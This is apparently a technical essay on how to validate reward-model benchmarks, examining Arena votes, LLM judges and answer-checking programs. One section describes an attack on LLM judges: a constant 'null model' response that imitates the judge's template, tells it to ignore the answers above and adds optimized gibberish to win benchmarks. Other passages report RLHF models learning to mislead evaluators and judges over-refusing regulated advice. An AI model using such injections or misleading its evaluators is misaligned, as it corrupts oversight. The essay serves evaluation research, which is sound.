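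### How much the 0.77 can bear

The main weakness is the small sample of nine reward models. With a sample that size and the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95.

Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene reward models. Calculated from the hard-prompt accuracies in the table, the correlation with Arena score is 0.71 for all nine reward models but only 0.28 without those two, so there is little evidence that PPE can be used to distinguish between the other seven. Four of PPE's nine authors also helped to develop Athene. That doesn't make the result wrong, since thousands of strangers cast the votes without knowing which model was which.

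Frick and colleagues also searched for the metrics that predict best, comparing seven metrics in seven categories of prompt and five metrics on five tests, which makes 74 correlations with the same nine scores. A metric unrelated to the outcome would reach a correlation of 0.77 by chance slightly less than 1% of the time. If all 74 were independent and uninformative, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 is about 43%. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but picking the best of many correlations still makes it look stronger than it would be on new reward models.

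Voting noise is a minor problem here. The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and each has a standard error of about 5. That gives a reliability of roughly 0.92, so noise would shrink a true correlation by only about 4%. More votes on the same nine policies would therefore have added little. It would have helped much more to test more reward models or to train several policies with each one. Frick and colleagues trained only one policy per reward model, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

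The negative result for RewardBench also needs careful interpretation. Frick and colleagues picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart, so the models' scores on it covered a narrow range. The result is a good reason not to choose among top reward models by their RewardBench scores, but it provides little evidence about whether RewardBench can separate good reward models from bad ones.

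Frick and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the experiment. Cost restricted them to nine reward models, and they used one base model and DPO instead of PPO. The training was also off-policy, so the reward models scored only responses that the base model wrote before training. Under PPO, the reward model keeps scoring new responses as the policy changes, which gives training many more chances to reinforce responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model that works well under DPO could therefore fail under PPO. Frick and colleagues say that their results hold for the base model and training method they used, and that other methods need separate tests.

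### What voters reward besides quality

Of the two InternLM2 reward models in the table, InternLM2-20B-Reward was better than InternLM2-7B-Reward at picking out correct answers (63% to 60%), but voters rated the policy trained with it 31 points lower than the policy trained with the 7B model. A single training run for each proves little, but the result is a reminder that a vote records which answer a visitor liked, and the visitor may have had no way of knowing which was right.

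Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) asked annotators to rate responses overall and to mark specific kinds of error. The overall ratings reflected most kinds fairly well but gave too little weight to factual errors. When the researchers had language models write responses in a more or less assertive tone, annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in the assertive responses. This weakens the natural remedy for careless preferences, which is to ask people to look for errors. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's responses more assertive. If reward models differ in how far they push a policy toward assertiveness, the annotators' bias can affect a validation correlation.

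In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had trained the models to deceive. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

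That result casts doubt on votes as an outcome measure. Voters who can't check the answers may prefer a policy that has learned to sound right over one that is right more often, and a benchmark with labels from similar people could share that bias. PPE takes its human preference labels from Arena, so shared bias could have contributed to its 0.77.

Both studies used models that are several generations old, and it isn't clear whether the problem has grown or shrunk since then. Current models make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. But Arena notes that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and differences in quality become subtler. This suggests that the remaining errors are harder for a visitor to catch.

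Arena now treats its votes as an incomplete measure of factual accuracy. In July 2026, it introduced a leaderboard that combines votes with checks on whether the claims in each response are true. Arena reports labelling more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. The combined score weights factual accuracy at 25% by default, which the company says is enough to keep a factually inaccurate model from reaching the top. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the setting as optional, so the standard scores still exclude these checks.

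The combined score has the same drawback for validating a reward model benchmark as any average of two outcome measures. It could hide that a policy gained votes while its claims got worse.

Careless voting is a different and probably smaller problem, because arbitrary votes add noise rather than a shared bias. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This kind of filter needs several votes from the same person to detect a pattern, and the median voter in the PPE experiment cast only one.

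### Private testing and Llama 4 Maverick

Arena is also a business that sells evaluations to companies, including the developers of the models it ranks, and it lets developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Critics argued in 2025 that this arrangement had distorted the public leaderboard. They said that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score, that makers of proprietary models received much more of the voting data than open-source developers, and that the platform had retired many models without announcing it.

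Selecting the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it treats a model's score as stable. In PPE, about 2,000 votes gave a standard error of 5 points, which suggests that 1,000 votes would give a standard error of about 7. The best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points too high on average. Collecting new votes on the selected version removes this inflation, because its luck in the first votes doesn't carry over. When Arena has tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

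Fresh votes don't help if a developer has used private tests to learn what voters like. The score still measures the votes accurately, but the votes may no longer track quality. LMArena has defended the practice by saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". That defence is fair if preferences are the goal, but weak if they are supposed to be evidence of something else, such as whether the answers are correct.

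The issue became widely known in April 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score near the top of the leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released to the public. The public version ranked far lower once voters had tried it. A sample ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source scoring code, lists the tuned version as "llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental".

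Arena's current policy, dated April 2026, addresses the mismatch between tested and released models. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena still shares conversation data with the developers of the unreleased models it tests.

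### Running a closed cohort

Most of these complaints don't apply to an experiment like PPE's. Frick and colleagues decided in advance which policies to enter, matched them evenly against each other, and published every score. No company could withdraw a bad result, and neither uneven sampling nor retired models could affect the ranking. When answer positions are balanced, a bias towards the answer on the left is mostly harmless, and a preference for models from a particular organisation should matter little when all the policies are copies of the same base model.

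Meta's experimental version of Maverick did well on Arena because its developers had tuned it to suit the people who vote there. A reward model trained on Arena votes tunes a policy to those voters in much the same way. In a closed cohort, that policy would have an advantage over one whose reward model learned from other people, even if its answers were no better. The advantage is legitimate if the benchmark is supposed to predict popularity with Arena's visitors. If the benchmark is supposed to predict how useful the policy will be to doctors or programmers, the researchers need votes from those groups.

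Selective reporting can also happen on a smaller scale. A team repeats the private testing problem if it trains three policies with each reward model and enters only the best of the three. The same problem arises if a team tries several versions of a benchmark and reports only the one that agrees best with the votes.

The number of votes required also limits this method. A team would need about 500 direct votes to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two policies 44 points apart, the full range in PPE. For a 10-point difference, it would need about 9,500, which is most of what PPE collected for the whole cohort. The bottom four policies in PPE were within 4 points of each other, too close for any realistic number of votes to rank them reliably.

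Arena now offers a much faster alternative called AutoEval. It trains a reward model on millions of past votes and uses that model's votes on new entrants until enough people have voted. Arena tested the method on language models released after the end of April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The rank correlation with live scores was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points.

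These results are impressive for ranking newly released models, but they don't make AutoEval a safe substitute for votes when evaluating reward models. The outcome measure would be another reward model, which could share training data and mistakes with the ones under test. A policy trained to exploit one of those mistakes would score well on both, while a human voter might notice the problem. Arena's test doesn't cover that case, because it used released language models and not policies trained against a series of similar reward models. A team that wants to use AutoEval for this should first collect human votes on at least some of its own policies and check that AutoEval agrees with them.

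## Using model judges as the outcome measure

A team that can't wait for thousands of human votes can ask a language model to judge the answers instead. The three best-known such tests are AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Style Outweighs Substance* that many papers on preference training rely mainly or entirely on these tests. They are cheap, and their scores match human rankings well when the models differ widely. The policies in a validation study usually differ much less, so errors that hardly affect a public leaderboard can decide the study's result.

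### How the tests produce a score

| Test | Prompts | What the judge does | Usual baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | Picks the better of two answers | GPT-4-1106-Preview | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts | Compares two answers on a five-point scale, in both orders | GPT-4-0314 | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 | None | Mean of 160 grades |

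AlpacaEval 2 shows the judge an instruction, the policy's answer and an answer from a fixed baseline model. The win rate averages the judge's probability of choosing the policy's answer, so a narrow preference counts less than a confident one. The test also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length.

In Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the policy's answer with the baseline's and gives one of five verdicts, ranging from the policy's answer being much better to the baseline's being much better. It makes this comparison twice per prompt, swapping the order of the two answers, for a total of 1,000 judgments per policy. The test fits a Bradley-Terry model to these judgments and converts the result to a win rate against the baseline.

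*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of model judges, introduced MT-Bench. The benchmark has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. The judge grades each turn separately, without seeing a rival answer.

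### Changing the judge or the baseline

The name of a test doesn't fully specify the measure, because the judge and baseline can vary. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge for all three tests. Its baselines were GPT-4o for AlpacaEval and GPT-4-1106-Preview for Arena-Hard. The paper's scores can be compared with each other but not with scores from the usual setup.

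Changing only the judge can make a large difference to a model's win rate. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with two open models as judges. Against the same baseline, it was 38.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge and 19.7% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Judges can disagree about what makes an answer good, which can change the validation correlation in a way that a uniformly harsher judge wouldn't. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A reward model that favours declining these requests would probably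 look better with Haiku as the judge than with any of the other five.

The baseline matters partly because a gap between two policies is harder to detect when the baseline is much stronger than both. Suppose one policy beats another 56% of the time, the gap between the best and worst policies in the PPE experiment. Against a baseline as strong as the weaker policy, their win rates would be 50% and 56%. Against a baseline that beats the weaker policy 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 5% and 6.3%. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.8 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the gap is about half as large relative to the standard error with the stronger baseline. Small policies are commonly compared with baselines this much stronger. One 8-billion-parameter model in Feuer and colleagues' experiments scored 4.3% on Arena-Hard before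 preference training.

The choice of baseline can also change how the policies rank, because a judge's preferences may be inconsistent across pairs. Policy A may beat B directly but do worse than B against a particular baseline. When Feuer and colleagues changed the parts of Arena-Hard one at a time, the baseline and the judge's instructions affected the results most. Having the judge write its own answer first, or compare each pair of answers in both orders, made little difference. Replacing the prompts with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians also had little effect, which suggests that the judge responds more to general features of an answer than to its subject.

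### Position

To measure position bias, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of similar answers. They then showed each pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of pairs and whichever came second on 5%.

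This is a hard test, since even people might struggle to choose between two such answers. But copies of one base model trained with different reward models may also give similar answers, so the hard case is the relevant one. The usual remedy is to count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. This removes the systematic advantage but loses information. With GPT-4's figures, 35% of these pairs would become ties just because the verdict changed with the order.

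The direction of the bias depends on the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4 still tended to favour the first answer, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct strongly favoured the last. The problem persists in newer models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that can read both images and text varied widely in how consistent their verdicts were when the order changed.

### Length

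It is harder to say how much of a model judge's preference for long answers is an error, because people prefer them too. In the human comparisons collected for AlpacaEval, annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time, GPT-4 68% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 78%. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) re-examines the MT-Bench judgments and found that length was strongly correlated with win rate for both GPT-4 and the human experts. Longer answers may contain more useful material, or people and model judges may both be giving credit for padding.

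To test a model judge for length bias, an experiment has to add length without adding content. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 9%, or two of the 23.

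GPT-4's good result did not hold in every setting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued for opposing answers, with a limit of 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Ratings rose with the word limit, and the judge favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones.

Recent estimates of judges' bias toward longer answers differ a lot. Katoch and colleagues estimate from the MT-Bench data that an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of the time when the two models are equally good. *MM-JudgeBias* reports that its judges were affected more by wordier versions of the same answer than by changes of position. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias. The estimates may differ partly because the bias depends on the model family, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) found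 using 375 controlled pairs. A correction fitted to one provider's judge may therefore fail on another's.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared six models' win rates under model judges and human judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than under human judges, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to show that the judges preferred their own answers. They note that a controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style is likely to change its quality.

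Katoch and colleagues add a judge's preference for models from its own provider to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate it together with position, length and each model's ability. For GPT-4, the estimate is 0.411, enough for a model from its provider to win about 60% of comparisons with an equally good model from another provider. This is more than twice the effect of one standard deviation of length.

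The full set of corrections reversed the order of about 10% of model pairs, judging by the reported rank correlation of 0.80 between the rankings with and without them. The self-preference estimate of 0.411 is tentative, because it has no uncertainty interval and because the corrections raised the ability estimates of models from the judge's provider, when removing a bias in their favour should have lowered them. Other terms in the model might account for the increase, but the paper gives no explanation. The data are GPT-4's judgments of models from 2023, but *MM-JudgeBias* found that newer judges still tended to give their own outputs higher scores, so the preference evidently persists in some form.

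In a validation study, a judge's preference for its own model family matters little when every policy starts from the same base model. It becomes a problem if some reward models were trained on labels from the judge or a related model, because those reward models may push their policies towards answers that resemble the judge's own.

### A constant answer that wins

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how far a judge's score could depart from quality by entering "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. They first tried persuasive texts, such as a claim to have met every criterion for accuracy and relevance. These won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.

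The successful version imitates the layout of the judge's own instructions. It includes an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge treats these as the real answers and, since they are identical, tends to pick the first. Zheng, Pang and colleagues arranged the fake labels so that this choice favors the null model whether its text appears first or second. This structure alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. They then added a string of mostly meaningless text, making random changes and keeping those that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They used instructions from a different dataset for this search, so they didn't need the test prompts.

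| Test | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, first-turn grade | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The obvious defences didn't work well. A filter for improbable text failed to catch the fake task on its own. Hiding the judge's exact instructions also helped little. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, a search using reworded instructions still produced responses with length-controlled win rates of 90% or more under the original instructions.

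The experiment shows that a model can get a top score on these tests without answering a single question. This is a serious problem for public leaderboards, where developers have a motive to cheat. It matters much less for ordinary policies, because the reward model that trains them doesn't use the judge's template and wouldn't reward fake judging instructions. The judge also rejected irrelevant persuasive texts that didn't imitate its instructions.

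The risk is greater if the same judge also provides the training reward, because the policy then has many chances to find text that the judge overrates. A separate question is whether an ordinary policy can raise its score by much simpler means, such as writing longer responses.

### Style and substance

A more likely problem for ordinary policies is that a judge detects errors but gives them too little weight. To study this, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, with 152,380 test items in total. It separately scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which they treat as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared models before and after DPO, using the same preference data each time. Each row below is a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on a different dataset.

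| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in all three cases and more than doubled for Magpie. World knowledge scores fell in all three. Safety scores rose clearly for Magpie and slightly for the other two, while the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error.

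Feuer and colleagues also tried five methods of preference training in the UltraChat setting. Across the resulting policies, Arena-Hard scores correlate at −0.69 with world knowledge and −0.94 with instruction following. Five policies is a very small sample, and their instruction-following scores differ by only about four points, with intervals of roughly ±3.5 points. Still, a study that used Arena-Hard as its outcome measure would have ranked these policies almost in reverse order of how well they followed checkable instructions.

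The paper's abstract goes further, stating that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, but its comparison of eight leading models is less clear. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests with known answers. With eight models, the 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, which is too wide to rule out either a moderate negative correlation or a strong positive one.

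To study how judges reach their verdicts, Feuer and colleagues next had four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give style the most weight.

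These correlations don't establish that, because a judge that likes an answer may mark it up on every criterion, as human raters often do. The paper's own analysis found that ratings for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together. The rating instructions also defined style as varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone without formulaic lists, rather than the length and markdown that critics of model judges usually have in mind.

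Their second experiment is more direct because it changes the answers. They altered every one of the best policy's answers in the same way and measured how much the Arena-Hard score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

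The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wrong answers had one altered fact each, while the sarcastic ones had a new tone throughout, and compression may have removed useful explanation. But the 13% is worrying on its own. If a reward model led its policy to make an important mistake in every answer, the policy would keep most of its score, and a small improvement in presentation could more than make up for the loss.

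Model judges sometimes miss errors in answers to questions they can solve themselves. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including questions it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was judging seem to have misled it. When it first solved the problem on its own and then used that solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20 trials. A judge with a reference solution is therefore a better outcome measure for maths than the same judge without one.

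The newest judge Feuer and colleagues used dates from October 2024. Current models make fewer factual mistakes, so they may also penalise them more when judging. The sizes in the table shouldn't be applied to a current judge without repeating the test, which is easy to do on a sample of one's own answers.

### The case for judges

Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to MT-Bench questions. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%. When people disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its explanation, they called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

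A model judge is also more consistent than human annotators. On the AlpacaEval data, the variance of the annotations was 14.6 for GPT-4 and 34.3 for humans, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority human view slightly more often than an individual annotator did. A team that keeps the judge's version and instructions fixed can add a policy months later and compare it with the earlier ones. This is harder with live votes because the voters and their prompts change.

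Feuer and colleagues spent about $40 to score a set of models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At that price, a team could test several times as many reward models as the nine in PPE, or train several policies with each reward model.

Judges do not reward every superficial feature. Feuer and colleagues added authoritative-looking references to a policy's answers, expecting they might impress the judge. The score fell by almost half, and the judge often criticised the references as unnecessary.

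Finally, judge scores can rank models almost exactly as humans do. On the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. This figure is the least useful one for validating a reward model benchmark, though supporters of such tests tend to emphasise it.

### From different models to similar policies

Very different models are easy to rank correctly. In Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' MT-Bench results, scores ranged from 2.6 for LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to 9.0 for GPT-4, and almost any sensible judge would put those two in the right order. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on pairs of models with very different win rates, but only about 70% of the time on pairs with similar win rates, where a coin toss would score 50%.

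A judge's correlation with true quality can be much lower when the models being compared are similar in quality. Suppose a judge's scores equal true quality plus an independent error and have a correlation of 0.97 with quality across a varied set of models. The variance of the error is then about 6% of the variance of quality. If the standard deviation of quality is only a seventh as large in a set of policies, and the error stays the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.50.

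A seventh is a realistic figure. Yang and colleagues compared 13 policies trained by different preference methods with a Llama-3.1-8B policy that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The MT-Bench scores ranged from 6.63 to 7.56. That range is about a seventh of the gap between the scores of LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, though the two studies used different judges.

The error due to the judge's biases may also shrink if similar policies have similar styles. But reward models can push copies of the same base model towards different lengths and tones, which would keep that error large.

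In Yang and colleagues' results, two tests that use the same judge agree on one set of policies but not on a similar set. The AlpacaEval win rate and the MT-Bench score have a correlation of 0.78 across the 14 Llama policies, but −0.23 across 14 policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B in the same ways. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both compare answers in pairs, still have a correlation of 0.71 across the Qwen policies.

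MT-Bench may be too small to rank the Qwen policies reliably. If individual grades have a standard deviation of two points, which is a guess, the mean of 160 grades has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than the 0.13 standard deviation of the 14 Qwen scores. Using the same questions for every policy cancels some of that noise, but probably not enough. The Llama policies were easier to rank because their scores were about twice as spread out.

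These policies differ in training method, whereas the policies in a validation study would differ only in the reward model used to train them and could be even more alike. A more direct test of a judge would be to have it rank policies that differ only in this way and that people have already compared. The nine policies from the PPE experiment would be suitable, since they share a base model and a training method and each has about 2,000 human votes.

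## Using tasks with checkable answers as the outcome measure

In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, making answers sarcastic lowered their Arena-Hard score by 96%. On a maths test marked by a program, the same tone would not have lowered the score as long as the final numbers were right, because the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Frick and colleagues describe labels from such programs as "naturally unbiased by response style". That is mostly true, but the labels are accurate only if the program finds the answer in the response, the stored answer is right, and the tests cover the task. Any of these conditions can fail, and some of the failures depend on the response's style.

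### How the programs work

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer. The scoring program searches the response for a number and compares it with the stored answer. MATH consists of competition problems, whose answers can be fractions or algebraic expressions. Models usually put the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the program checks whether the contents match the reference.

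IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a few lines of code can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. HumanEval+ has models write short Python functions and runs each one on unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. A function counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Much of the difficulty in scoring maths responses is finding the final answer in the text. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a typical series of rules for GSM8K. The program looks first for text after a "####" marker, which the dataset's solutions use, then for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the final answer is". If those fail, it takes a number written with commas or the last number in the text. If it still finds no answer, it marks the response wrong.

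### When a scoring error changes the ranking

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes, mostly in settings where the checker supplies a training reward. Their notation is useful here too. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. A policy with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

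$$m = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,a$$

One rule-based checker in their review had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With those error rates, policies with true accuracies of 60% and 70% would score 53.8% and 62.7%. A language model checking answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so the same two policies would score 63.7% and 68.7%. The language model checker would shrink the ten-point gap to five, which makes sampling noise matter more but doesn't change the order. Apart from noise, the correlation with a benchmark doesn't change either, because every policy's score is the same linear function of its true accuracy.

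This holds only if the error rates are the same for every policy. If the checker wrongly rejects correct responses more often for one reward model's policy, that policy scores lower for reasons other than correctness. A checker whose error rate averages 10% but varies between reward models can therefore distort a validation study more than one with a constant rate of 20%.

### Correct answers that the program rejects

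Rule-based maths checkers seldom accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of accepted answers are correct. But the same checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general-science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, even though every answer was mathematically identical to the reference.

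To isolate the effect of answer extraction, Verma (2026) scored the same GSM8K responses from Qwen3-8B in three ways in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Requiring a number after the "####" marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

A limit on response length can have a similar effect. When Verma capped responses at 256 tokens, 59.2% reached the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, almost all finished and accuracy was 93.18%. Under a tight cap, a reward model that favours long explanations would appear bad at maths.

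These errors can affect some models more than others. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) had both a program and people extract the final answers from GSM8K responses. With the answers people extracted, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 95.2%. With the program's, they scored 80.2% and 89.8%, which put GPT-4 Turbo almost ten points ahead. The program took the last number in each response, so it could fail when a model added something after its answer.

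### How a preference for boxes can look like maths skill

The same thing can happen between reward models. Suppose a policy answers 60% of problems correctly and boxes 80% of its answers, and boxing is unrelated to correctness. The extractor reads only boxed answers. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and a reward model picks one. Reward model F always picks a boxed response, but its picks are no more likely to be correct than a random response. Reward model M raises the share of correct answers to 70% and selects without regard to boxing.

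| Selection | Correct (%) | Boxed (%) | Score with a box-only extractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| Reward model F | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Reward model M | 70 | 80 | 56 |

F gains 12 points over random selection and beats M without improving the answers. An extractor that also recognised answers outside boxes would score random selection and F at 60% and M at 70%.

F's preference is plausible. If a developer trained a maths reward model on labels from an extractor that only read boxed answers, the extractor would have marked every correct answer without a box as wrong. A benchmark labelled with the same extractor would then favour F too. Malik and colleagues guarded against this in the maths part of RewardBench 2. They took the majority answer from several strong models as the reference and had Llama 3.1 8B judge which responses matched it. Those judgments contained errors,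 so they then checked every item by hand.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) estimates the size of the effect for reinforcement learning on maths problems. Lyu tested four pairs of models, each a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained successor, on multiple-choice questions outside maths. He scored the same outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. Training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points with the public extractors, but by only 4.0 points with the more permissive one, so 82% of the apparent gain came from a change of format. When language models read the responses in place of his extractor, that share was 77%.

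The size of the format gain depends heavily on the setting. Lyu found almost none on GSM8K and MATH-500 with extractors that read the last box, because both the base and the trained models already boxed nearly every answer. A 32-billion-parameter pair of base and trained models also showed almost none. But *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) found a format gain on MATH, where its trained model gained about 2.5 points when only boxed answers counted and about 1.25 when unboxed answers also counted. The entire difference came from problems on which the base model hadn't boxed its answer.

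Neither study compared reward models, so the size of the problem in validation studies is unknown. A team can easily check for it by rescoring its stored responses with a second extractor. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) did something similar, using Llama-3 70B to look again for the final answer in every response that the rules had marked wrong. Wrong responses rarely passed under either method, but a response reading "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls", for example, can pass when the right answer is 2.

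### Wrong answer keys

Some answer keys contain errors. In a random sample of 1,000 GSM8K test problems, *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. It found them by checking where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key, so it would have missed any errors that o3 shared.

Having 2% faulty questions hardly matters when policies score around 60%, but it matters when scores are close to 100%. With the larger cap, Verma's Qwen3-8B failed about 68 problems in every 1,000, and up to 20 of those failures could be due to faulty questions. Wrong answer keys can also count against the better policy. On one GSM8K question discussed in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 107 of 134 models, including every frontier reasoning model, followed the more natural reading of the wording, which is incorrect according to the answer key.

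That audit also found mislabelled items in RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark. One prompt asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The response labelled better makes general remarks about school safety, while the one labelled worse correctly points out that white clouds are harmless.

Reviewing test questions can reduce these errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that label errors had hidden real model failures, including on elementary word problems. Reviewing a whole test by hand is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to select 50 suspicious questions per benchmark for experts to review. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the selected questions had real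 flaws.

### Unit tests that are too lenient or too strict

The original HumanEval tests accepted a lot of incorrect code. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that the expansion lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. The tests in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of one base model's samples that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, which suggests that the longer tests were sometimes too strict.

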